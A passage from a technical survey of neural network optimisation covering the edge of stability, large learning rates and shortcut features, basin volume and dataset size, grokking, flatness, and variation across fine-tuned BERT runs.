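|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), shortcut has the larger value | about 50% | at most 5% |
| (2, 1), intended feature has the larger value | under 1% | at least 45% |

In the first row, the large step moves the network from the shortcut to the intended rule. Each update multiplies u1 by 1 + 2hr and u2 by 1 + 4hr, where r = 1 − score is the error. The square of the first factor exceeds the second by 4h²r², so u1²/u2 rises whenever the error is not zero. Very small steps barely change this ratio, but large steps overshoot repeatedly and keep raising it until the weights reach a stable fit. In the second row, the features swap roles, so the same process moves the network towards the shortcut.

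### The edge of stability

The limit matters because training tends to make the loss sharper. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured this with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples in every update. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with steps too small for the limit to matter, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rises to 2/h and then hovers at or just above that value. The training loss fluctuates from one update to the next but keeps falling over longer periods. The researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

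One of their experiments shows that the step size holds the sharpness down. They trained a network at a step size of 0.01 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. Training with a step size so small that the sharpness never reaches the limit is possible but slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 updates, compared with 1,000 at a larger step size.

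Momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 raises the limit on sharpness from 2/h to 3.8/h, where h is the step size. It therefore allows sharper minima at the same nominal step size, even though it makes movement in a constant direction ten times faster.

The calculation for a fixed curvature predicts that training should diverge once the sharpness passes the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why it usually does not, building on earlier work by Damian and others. Let w̄ be the average position of the oscillating weights, v the steepest direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

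∇R(w̄) + x·S·v + ½·x²·∇S.

The second term drives the oscillation. It changes sign with x, so it averages out over successive updates. The third term depends on x², so it keeps the same sign. It points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, and gradient descent moves the opposite way. Larger oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness, which makes the oscillations shrink, and then the sharpness starts to rise again.

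Averaged over time, the training path follows gradient descent with a penalty on sharpness that is just strong enough to stop sharpness from rising. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived this averaged path informally, but in their experiments it closely predicted the long-term path of real networks. They do not explain why sharpness tends to rise in the first place.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if the limit is above the network's initial sharpness and the effective step size allows the rise. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds that the measured limits differ systematically from the theoretical ones in ways that depend on the optimiser. The term "hovering" can also be misleading, because in a one-weight example from *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), the weight jumps back and forth between a flatter point below the limit and a sharper point above it.

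### What mini-batch noise adds

When training uses small random batches, the sharpness of the full training loss levels off below 2/h, where h is the step size, and smaller batches give lower values. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient and found that a weighted average of this curvature over batches settles at 2/h.

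The loss can go up and down when training has not reached the stability limit, because noise alone keeps the weights moving, even in a flat region. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two cases by increasing the step size or reducing the batch size during training. If noise alone causes the oscillations, they widen and quickly settle again. If training is at the stability limit, the weights abruptly leave the region and the loss jumps.

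Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why noise lowers the sharpness. It makes the oscillations along the steepest direction larger, which strengthens the x² term. They predict that the sharpness settles below 2/h by about

h·β·σ² / (4α),

where α measures how fast training raises the sharpness, β how strongly oscillations reduce it, and σ² the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ², so it should double the gap if nothing else changes. They report that the formula matched measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

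### Oscillating along a shortcut

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, connect the shape of the loss around the weights to particular features. They tracked a ResNet-18's loss on every training image and picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single update. These often formed two groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

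Early in training, a network has no features good enough to tell a bird from a plane, but it can detect sky, so it learns to predict "plane" when it detects sky. That lowers the loss on planes and raises it on birds. As the network becomes more sensitive to sky, a small change in the weights has a large effect on both groups, so the loss is sharp in that direction. The updates start to overshoot, and the loss is high first on one group and then on the other. Eventually the loss may spike, which can force the network to rely less on sky.

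This account suggests that a larger step size should make shortcuts harder to keep. But Rosenfeld and Risteski chose the groups by eye and did not measure performance on data where the shortcut fails.

### Larger steps on data with a shortcut

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made that measurement in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Their training sets pair a harder intended feature that always predicts the label with an easy shortcut that agrees with the label on most examples but contradicts it on a few. In Colored MNIST, for example, the shape of a handwritten digit determines the label, and its colour contradicts the label in 2.5% of the training images.

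The share is also 2.5% for Double MNIST, which places a dim digit next to a brighter one that serves as the shortcut. It is 10% for the other artificial datasets:

- **Parity:** the label is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and the shortcut is the same property of a shorter list.
- **Moon-star:** the label is a shape, and the shortcut is its position in the image.
- **MNIST-CIFAR:** the label is the object in a photograph, and the shortcut is a digit joined to it.
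- **Corrupted CIFAR-10:** the label is the object, and the shortcut is the type of distortion applied to the image.

On the test sets for these six, the shortcut is unrelated to the label, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would score 50% on the first two and 10% on the rest, including Colored and Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues trained most networks at a constant step size, without weight penalties, until the networks fitted every training example. They averaged most results over at least three runs.

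The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracies across the step sizes they tried. Accuracy generally rises with the step size in their plots, but the lowest and highest values may not come from the smallest and largest steps.

| Data | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Moon-star | Fully connected | 74.3% | 81.2% |
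| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| CelebA faces, worst group | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The last row uses natural photographs. The network had to recognise gender and could use hair colour as a shortcut. The accuracy is for the combination of gender and hair colour on which it did worst. Even with the best setting, the network misclassified more than half of that group. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar pattern for Waterbirds.

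The gain depends heavily on the network. On Colored MNIST, accuracy varied with the step size by 3 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. On MNIST-CIFAR, the fully connected network gained only 0.1 points. Networks trained with larger steps also kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which removes some units.

### Comparison with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings one at a time, including an L1 penalty and focal loss. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, and focal loss gives more influence to examples that the network classifies poorly. The table shows the highest accuracy that ResNet18 reached with each setting.

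| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Adaptive SAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| L2 penalty added to large steps | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

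Large steps do well on all three datasets, but several alternatives come within about a point, and an L2 penalty does better on Double MNIST. Batch size and momentum are not fully independent alternatives to step size, since they also change how far and how noisily the weights move. Combining large steps with an L2 penalty gave the best results.

The benefit of the L2 penalty seems to conflict with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that penalties can increase reliance on a shortcut. One possible reason for the difference is that these networks can memorise the few examples that contradict the shortcut. A penalty discourages memorising, so it could favour the intended feature, which fits all the examples.

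Picking the best value of each setting, as the table does, requires test data on which the shortcut fails.

### Photographs without a known shortcut

Large steps often improve accuracy on ordinary image datasets too. Barsbey and colleagues suggest this is partly because these datasets contain hidden shortcuts. To test this, they used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction.

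On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with large steps relied more on the outlines of objects, and less on backgrounds, colours and textures, than networks trained with small steps. The example pictures exaggerate the difference because they are ones that more than 75% of the large-step networks classified correctly but fewer than 25% of the small-step networks did.

The measurements over whole datasets are better evidence. A separate program marked the background of each image, and networks trained with larger steps had less of their total attribution there. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. These results fit the explanation but do not establish it, since a network could use the background less for some other reason and nobody has labelled the shortcuts in these images.

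Large steps matter mostly at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, lowering the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 1,000 updates, about two passes through the data, gave almost the full benefit of large steps.

### Confident errors on the exceptions

Networks learn the easy feature first, so early in training they classify most examples correctly and misclassify the ones that contradict it. Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps then make the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in both its right and wrong answers. Under cross-entropy, the confident wrong answers then dominate the loss and the gradient.

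Suppose 39 of 40 examples agree with a shortcut and one contradicts it, the same 2.5% share as in Colored MNIST. Suppose also that a two-class network uses only the shortcut and gives every example a score of the same size, s.

| Size of each score, s | Share of the loss from the exception | Share of the gradient strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3.66 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

At s = 3.66, the pull of the 39 examples towards the shortcut exactly balances the exception's pull away from it. Small steps approach this balance gradually. A large step can overshoot it, after which the exception's pull is stronger. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions separately.

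They tested the idea by recording the peak share of the batch loss that came from contradicting examples during training. Networks with a higher peak had higher test accuracy, and the correlation was very strong on several datasets. They also followed individual units in two networks trained on Colored MNIST. With large steps, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit's shape after about ten updates still did so at the end of training, whereas units that responded mainly to colour often changed.

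This evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to cap the loss on the contradicting examples, keep the large steps, and see whether the benefit disappears. The supporting theory is also limited. One result assumes that the part of the network that uses the intended feature has already stopped changing, so it cannot explain how the network learns that feature.

Two theoretical papers support the first stage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that when the shortcut is strong enough, the loss on examples that contradict it rises at the start of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple problem, that the network learns the shortcut first. In that problem, the shortcut then suppresses the intended feature, so a network may not recover from its early errors.

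Barsbey and colleagues' data also count against a rival explanation from Puli and colleagues, who suggested that large steps keep a network away from the maximum-margin solution by making its losses on the two groups more similar. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the ratio between the two groups' average losses was further from 1 after training with large steps.

### Whether flatness is needed

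The confident-error mechanism depends on the size of the scores and the shape of the cross-entropy loss. It acts early in training, long before the network settles, and does not need flat minima. The adaptive SAM results also suggest that seeking flatness is not enough. On MNIST-CIFAR, adaptive SAM reached 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for step size.

The two accounts can still describe the same event. When a step overshoots along the "sky means plane" direction, it crosses a steep valley and produces confident errors on birds. Barsbey and colleagues report early evidence that flatter minima are correlated with greater use of the intended feature, but that does not show which causes which.

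Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of staying at the stability limit more directly in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks with full-batch gradient descent. When the sharpness reached the limit, they split the run in two, continuing one copy unchanged and halving the step size in the other. They compared the losses on four groups of 50 images at equal training time, measured as step size times number of updates.

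With squared error, staying at the limit reduced the loss faster on unusual images with correct labels and on typical images with wrong labels. It slowed learning on typical, correctly labelled images and on those near the boundary between the classes. Learning sped up on the unusual images only if they differed from the rest in a shared direction. When Kwag and colleagues moved each unusual image the same distance in its own random direction, the speed-up largely disappeared.

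With cross-entropy, only the mislabelled images benefited from large steps. The network soon classified the unusual images confidently, so their gradients faded, while the mislabelled ones kept producing large errors. This is a problem for using large steps against shortcuts, because a confident error on a bird in front of the sky affects the gradient in the same way as one on a mislabelled plane. Large steps could therefore also push a network to memorise wrong labels. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

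### Where larger steps do not help

Other results also conflict with a general rule that larger steps improve robustness. Among the fine-tuned CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared, those trained with larger steps tended to do worse on drawings and difficult photographs. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that randomness in the data can keep a shortcut dominant on Colored MNIST, so noise does not always help. Neither study repeats Barsbey and colleagues' experiments.

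The usable range of step sizes is limited. Barsbey and colleagues stopped increasing the step size once any run diverged or lost more than 25% of its test accuracy, so their tables leave out the settings where large steps fail badly.

The stability limit is also a weak constraint on what a network computes, because it applies to the weights. Rescaling them can change the sharpness without moving the decision boundary, so the same boundary can be unstable at one scale and stable at another.

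The confident-error mechanism requires some training examples that the shortcut mislabels. In Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits joined to vehicles, the shortcut predicts every training label, so a network that relies on it makes no training errors for a larger step to amplify.

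## How more data changes which minima are found

A single training example that contradicts the shortcut changes the loss landscape itself.

In the two-weight classifier, the example (1, 2) requires w1 + 2·w2 > 0. Adding the point (1, −2) with its correct label, +1, also requires w1 − 2·w2 > 0. The weight directions that meet both conditions form a 53° wedge centred on the intended rule, (1, 0). Of the five classifiers in the earlier tables, only the intended rule and (3, −1) still fit.

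| | Original examples | With (1, −2) added |
|---|---|---|
| Weight directions that fit | 50% | 15% |
| Highest rate of contradicting the rule among the fits | 85% | 15% |
| Average rate among the fits | 37% | 7% |
| Share of fits with a rate below 10% | 20% | 68% |
| Maximum-margin direction | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

The new example removes 70% of the fits, but none of those that contradict the rule on less than 10% of inputs.

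Repeating the old examples does not have this effect, because a thousand copies of (1, 2) impose the same condition as one. The copies also don't outweigh the new example in the long run. With a thousand copies of (1, 2) and one of (1, −2), cross-entropy training brings w2 to about log(1,000)/4, or 1.7, where the two kinds of example have equal and opposite effects on w2. Meanwhile w1 keeps growing, so the boundary slowly turns towards the intended rule. Adding a million different examples would not help either if x2 equalled 2·x1 in all of them.

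### Large-data minima in a small-data landscape

In image datasets, more examples usually add conditions that a solution must satisfy. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko asked why training on a small dataset never reaches the solutions found by training on a large one. If the small dataset is part of the large one, those solutions also fit the small dataset, so they are already minima of its loss landscape.

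The researchers trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then measured the basin around each resulting minimum in the loss landscape of a small fraction. For MNIST, the fractions ranged from 60 images to all 60,000. They estimated basin sizes with the Monte Carlo method described earlier, using a loss cutoff of 0.1 and 500 random directions. To reduce the effect of rescaling, they scaled each direction to the size of the weights in each layer.

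The fully connected network trained on all the images reached 97.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the one trained on 60. Both fitted the 60 images, but the more accurate network had a much smaller basin in the 60-image landscape. The average and shortest distances to the edge of its basin were also smaller, so a few unusually long directions do not fully explain the difference in size. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

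Fan, Sandlund and Ko conclude that training on the small dataset misses the better solutions because their basins are too small. In this comparison, the sharper minima generalise better. Flatness still helped a little when the dataset stayed the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation found larger basins and raised the MNIST network's test accuracy from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 images, and from 97.7% to 97.8% with all of them. Training on all the images instead of 60 raised accuracy by about 30 points.

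### Why the poor basins disappear

If the network already classifies an added example confidently, the loss at the minimum hardly changes, but some weight changes that were harmless before now raise the loss, so the basin narrows. If the network gets the example wrong, the loss at the minimum rises, and once it passes 0.1, the basin no longer exists by this definition.

The network trained on 60 images misclassifies about a third of new images, and each wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so its average loss on new images is at least roughly 0.22. Adding about 50 new images to the original 60 is therefore enough to push its average loss on the combined set above 0.1. The network trained on the whole collection still fits the enlarged dataset, and its basin remains.

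In the experiments, basins almost always shrank as the dataset grew, and those of poorly generalising networks soon vanished. A minimum that had been comparatively small could then be the largest one left. Before those basins vanished, Fan, Sandlund and Ko found no clear pattern in how fast basins shrank, and some from large datasets shrank faster at first. As an exception, they made a basin grow by training a network on a collection dominated by some classes, measuring the basin on a balanced subset, and then adding images until the original imbalance returned.

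Searching for sharp minima would not reproduce the benefit of more data. Adding a few mislabelled images led training to much smaller basins than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp minima generalise poorly.

### A power law, and two tasks without one

For image classifiers, the basin that training finds shrinks as the dataset grows. If r is the longest distance to the edge of the basin and D is the number of training examples, then r is roughly proportional to D^α, where α is negative. The third column of the table is calculated from the values of α.

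| Network | Exponent α | Radius left after a 1,000-fold increase in data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0%, 75.5% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so when the radius shrinks to 28% of its original value, the estimated volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. On each dataset, the convolutional network is more accurate and its basins shrink less. Fan, Sandlund and Ko suggest that when a network is better suited to the task, its loss landscape on a small dataset already resembles the landscape of the full distribution.

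The exponents depend heavily on how one measures them. For the first network in the table, lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changes the exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and not scaling the directions changes it to −0.09. The paper also lists identical exponents and accuracies for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, which looks like a copying error.

The pattern fails on two other tasks: classifying points arranged in a spiral (a "swiss roll") and arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. With enough data, training found basins that were sometimes smaller than those of networks trained on still more data, and there was no power law.

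Fan, Sandlund and Ko reply that these small basins may be numerous enough to occupy more total volume. That is possible, but they did not count the basins. If a larger basin supports the volume hypothesis but a smaller one does not count against it, measuring single basins cannot refute the hypothesis. They also note that basin size varied about as much between random starts as between dataset sizes, and on the swiss roll the choice of loss threshold could reverse the ranking.

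Even for images, the evidence for selection by volume is indirect. The estimator gives only lower bounds on volume, although the consistent difference in distances makes a reversed ranking less likely. As with mislabelled examples, the comparison is also one-sided. The networks trained on more images had to fit thousands of additional examples, so their basins should be smaller even if gradient descent selected minima by something other than volume, such as margin. All the networks were small, and none was a language model. The extra images came from the same distribution as the test images, so the experiments do not show whether more data removes a shortcut that works throughout that distribution.

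### A late jump in test accuracy

Sometimes a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. This is called grokking, and researchers usually study it in modular arithmetic. The network trains on the correct answers for some pairs of numbers and soon memorises them, but its accuracy on other pairs stays low. After much more training on the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rises to nearly 100%.

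*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on modular addition memorise the training data without generalising when the dataset is below a critical size. Near that size, they generalise after a long delay. With more data, the number of steps they need to generalise falls from 3,500 to 500, while the time they take to memorise the data hardly changes.

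*How to explain grokking* (2024) treats the delay before generalisation as a random walk among zero-loss solutions that continues until training enters a wide valley, where the generalising solution probably lies. Fan, Sandlund and Ko measured the opposite trend in a network with one hidden layer, trained on about a third of the pairs modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed while the basin shrank steadily. It was already shrinking while test accuracy was flat, and it was smaller by the time accuracy rose.

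A sharp solution can still be simple, because weights that follow a regular pattern can have a short description, just as flat solutions can. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures how far one can compress a network during training and finds that its complexity rises and then falls.

### Why more data favours the general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to the size of the weights. They suppose that a network contains one mechanism that memorises answers and a general one that computes them. Both can fit the training data, but the general mechanism develops more slowly. If it also produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, weight decay gradually strengthens it at the expense of the memorising mechanism.

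The advantage of the general mechanism depends on the size of the dataset. Each new example adds one more answer for the memorising mechanism to store, while the general mechanism already handles it. Memorising should therefore need larger weights as the dataset grows, and above a critical dataset size it should need larger weights than the general solution.

Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence when the dataset was larger. Networks that had learned modular addition did not, although the results for both kinds varied a good deal between random initialisations.

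The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the task from the full dataset and continued training them on a subset. When the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero, even though the subset contained no new or wrong answers. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the critical size. With so few examples, memorising them again required smaller weights than generalising.

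Musat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay, training after memorisation minimises the size of the weights while staying on the surface of zero-loss solutions. The penalty moved the two-weight classifier from (−3, 2) along its line of perfect fits in the same way.

### Small weights or flat minima

Flatness plays no role in Varma and colleagues' account, but *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that networks need it to generalise. The paper uses relative flatness, which combines an estimate of curvature in the final layer with the size of that layer's weights. It finds that networks become flatter by this measure at about the time they begin to generalise.

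Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether seeking flat minima is enough for generalisation by training small transformers on modular addition with and without SAM and weight decay. None of the 180 runs that used SAM alone generalised, whereas 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, did. The table gives averages for one setting, a one-layer transformer adding numbers modulo 113. Lower values in the last two columns mean flatter minima.

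| Training | Runs that generalised | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 | 48.0 |
| SAM alone, radius 0.01 | 0 of 5 | 0.0007 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 0.0547 | 9.2 |

SAM alone gave flat solutions that did not generalise, so flatness is not sufficient for generalisation here. Whether it is necessary depends on how flatness is measured. The generalising networks are the sharpest by the largest eigenvalue, but their relative flatness is close to that of the SAM networks and varies widely between runs. Harwani objects that relative flatness can change with a classifier's confidence even when its predictions stay the same. The largest eigenvalue has the same weakness, as the earlier comparisons of sharpness showed.

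He also constructs two networks with exactly equal flatness. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two entries. The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example. The general network has one for each pattern of the first few entries, so many examples share a unit. Suppose each input has ten entries and the general network uses the first five, three more than necessary. With Harwani's formulas and a scale of 1, both networks have a Hessian trace of 12. The squared length of the general network's weights is 704 regardless of the number of training examples. For the memorising network it is 92 times the number of examples, so the general network has smaller weights once there are at least eight.

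When Harwani combined sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with weight decay, generalisation was up to four times faster, measured in passes through the data. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so this cut computation by at most about half.

Small weights do not fully explain grokking either. Varma and colleagues note that it can occur without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias may play a similar role. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites evidence that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can also produce delayed generalisation.

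In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) found generalising solutions with large weights. They applied Yang and colleagues' volume-counting method to a small transformer. At low training loss, solutions that generalised occupied far more volume than those that ordinary training reached before grokking. No low-volume bottleneck separated the two. An experimental optimiser based on the same method learned modular addition with almost no delay before generalising, and without weight decay.

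Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass, and grokking to the slow settling that follows. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that this analogy does not directly describe how the weights move, and attributes the delay before generalisation only to the weak gradients that remain once the loss is low. The volumes that Zhang, Shang and colleagues sampled also depend on the limits they placed on the weights to keep the total volume finite.

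Their result is compatible with the shrinking basins that Fan, Sandlund and Ko measured, because it concerns total volume and not the size of a single basin.

### Which examples change the rule

More data can make memorising harder without making a shortcut harder to use, because a reliable shortcut fits new examples as easily as the intended rule does. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that networks learn a shortcut more readily the more strongly it correlates with the correct label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that the shortcut dominates in the extreme case where this correlation is as strong as it can be.

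In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training and validation sets came from one type of view and every normal heart from another. Their classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on the validation images, but only about 40% on images with the views swapped.

They then tested whether counterexamples work better than an equal amount of other data. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of cars marked with a small patch, until adding the patch to pictures of other objects changed 33.5% of its predictions. They continued training it in two ways, with the same images and labels, but the images of other objects also carried the patch in only one of them.

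With a budget of 50, the marked counterexamples lowered the share of changed predictions by 23.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the unmarked images. The counterexamples did better from all five starting networks. They also raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%, but the patch still changed about 10% of predictions.

A second experiment used a model that searched an artificial five-dimensional space for the best region. The 19 runs in the table were chosen because the model wrongly ranked a broad, easily reached region above a narrow, better one. The table shows in how many of them the model reversed this ranking after receiving new, correct observations.

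| New observations | At random locations | Near the overlooked region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

In both experiments, Zhang, Ren and colleagues knew the error in advance and could choose data that addressed it. They acknowledge that they have no general method for finding unknown errors.

*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses a classifier to generate useful training examples, which are images with small, realistic changes that make the classifier switch its answer. On Waterbirds, training on these images improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12% over standard training.

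Training examples can also change which rule a model learns, even when they are consistent with the shortcut. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, but the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary gave the same answer for every question in the training set. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main auxiliary is "does".

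As a second task, the models had to copy statements unchanged. When the copied statements had no clause between the subject and its verb, none of the 50 random starts led to the correct rule for questions. When every copied statement contained such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. Copying a sentence does not show which auxiliary to move, so none of these examples contradicted the shortcut. Qin and colleagues suggest that predicting the words of statements with such a clause requires a model to track which verb belongs to which subject, and that the model can then use the same structure to form questions.

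A similar effect appeared in a task about matching verbs to their subjects, with the total number of examples held fixed. When 5% of sentences had interrupting clauses, most models matched the verb to the nearest noun. As that share rose to 50%, most learned to match it to the subject. Every model had perfect accuracy on test sentences from the training distribution.

Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the result less predictable. In the question task, some models switched between the correct rule and the shortcut throughout training. Those that settled applied one or the other to almost every new sentence, and with some mixtures the random start determined which. Separately, models trained on few distinct sentence structures memorised individual patterns and did not settle on either rule.

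## Fine-tuned language models: equal training fit, different rules

Qin and colleagues trained their small language models from random weights. Practitioners rarely do this for each new task. They usually take a model already pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples.

A pretrained model often fits the new task well after a small change to its weights, so the rule it learns depends heavily on its starting weights. In the table, three copies of the two-weight classifier train on the point (1, 2) for 1,000 updates, with cross-entropy loss and a step size of 0.1. Two start from weights that already give the training point a score of 5.

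| Starting weights | Final weights | Final loss | Contradicts the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5.29, 0.59) | 0.0015 | 4% |
| (0, 2.5) | (0.29, 3.09) | 0.0015 | 47% |
| (0, 0), no pretraining | (1.24, 2.48) | 0.0020 | 35% |

The first two copies end with the same loss but very different decision boundaries. In theory, training turns the weights of all three copies towards the maximum-margin direction, (1, 2), but the gradient is already so small that the starting weights still determine each copy's rule.

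Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured the region around such starting points by adding random noise to the weights. Within a certain distance, the models performed almost as well as before, but beyond it their abilities collapsed. Larger models tolerated more noise. Pretraining created a basin for basic language ability, and later training created basins for particular abilities such as mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as the weights stay inside these basins.

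But random noise almost never points in the most damaging direction. Chen and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply in the worst directions, and that fine-tuning designed to break a model moves the weights almost exactly along them. The size of a basin also describes abilities the model already has and does not determine which rule it will learn from new examples.

### One hundred copies of BERT

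McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model learn the same rule. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

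In MNLI, when the second sentence of a pair uses only words from the first, the first usually implies the second. A model that relies on this shortcut will wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested for the shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to distinguish it from an understanding of grammar. Each HANS pair has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

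| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The last two rows are parts of the third row. Every run followed the shortcut on passives, but on swapped subjects and objects, a model could fail completely or do better than guessing, depending on the random seed. This variation did not show up on MNLI, where pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the test examples on average.

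Some variation between seeds is only noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-Base 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21 points. This noise cannot explain the HANS results. If errors on different sentences were independent, a 400-sentence test would add a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, but the standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

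McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss landscape has many local minima that attract training equally, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. They did not examine the landscape itself. These minima would all fit the training data well, unlike local minima that leave a network with a high training loss.

### Barriers on the straight line between two models

One way to test the conjecture is to follow the straight line in weight space from one trained model to another. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between them as

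max over λ from 0 to 1 of R((1 − λ)·θ_A + λ·θ_B) − ½·(R(θ_A) + R(θ_B)).

The models have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. R can be the loss on the training examples or on held-out examples of the same kind.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this test to McCoy and colleagues' models. They took the five models that did best on the misleading word-overlap examples and the five that did worst. The lines between models in the same group had low barriers. On lines between models from different groups, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose, even though the models' accuracy on those examples differed by no more than about a percentage point.

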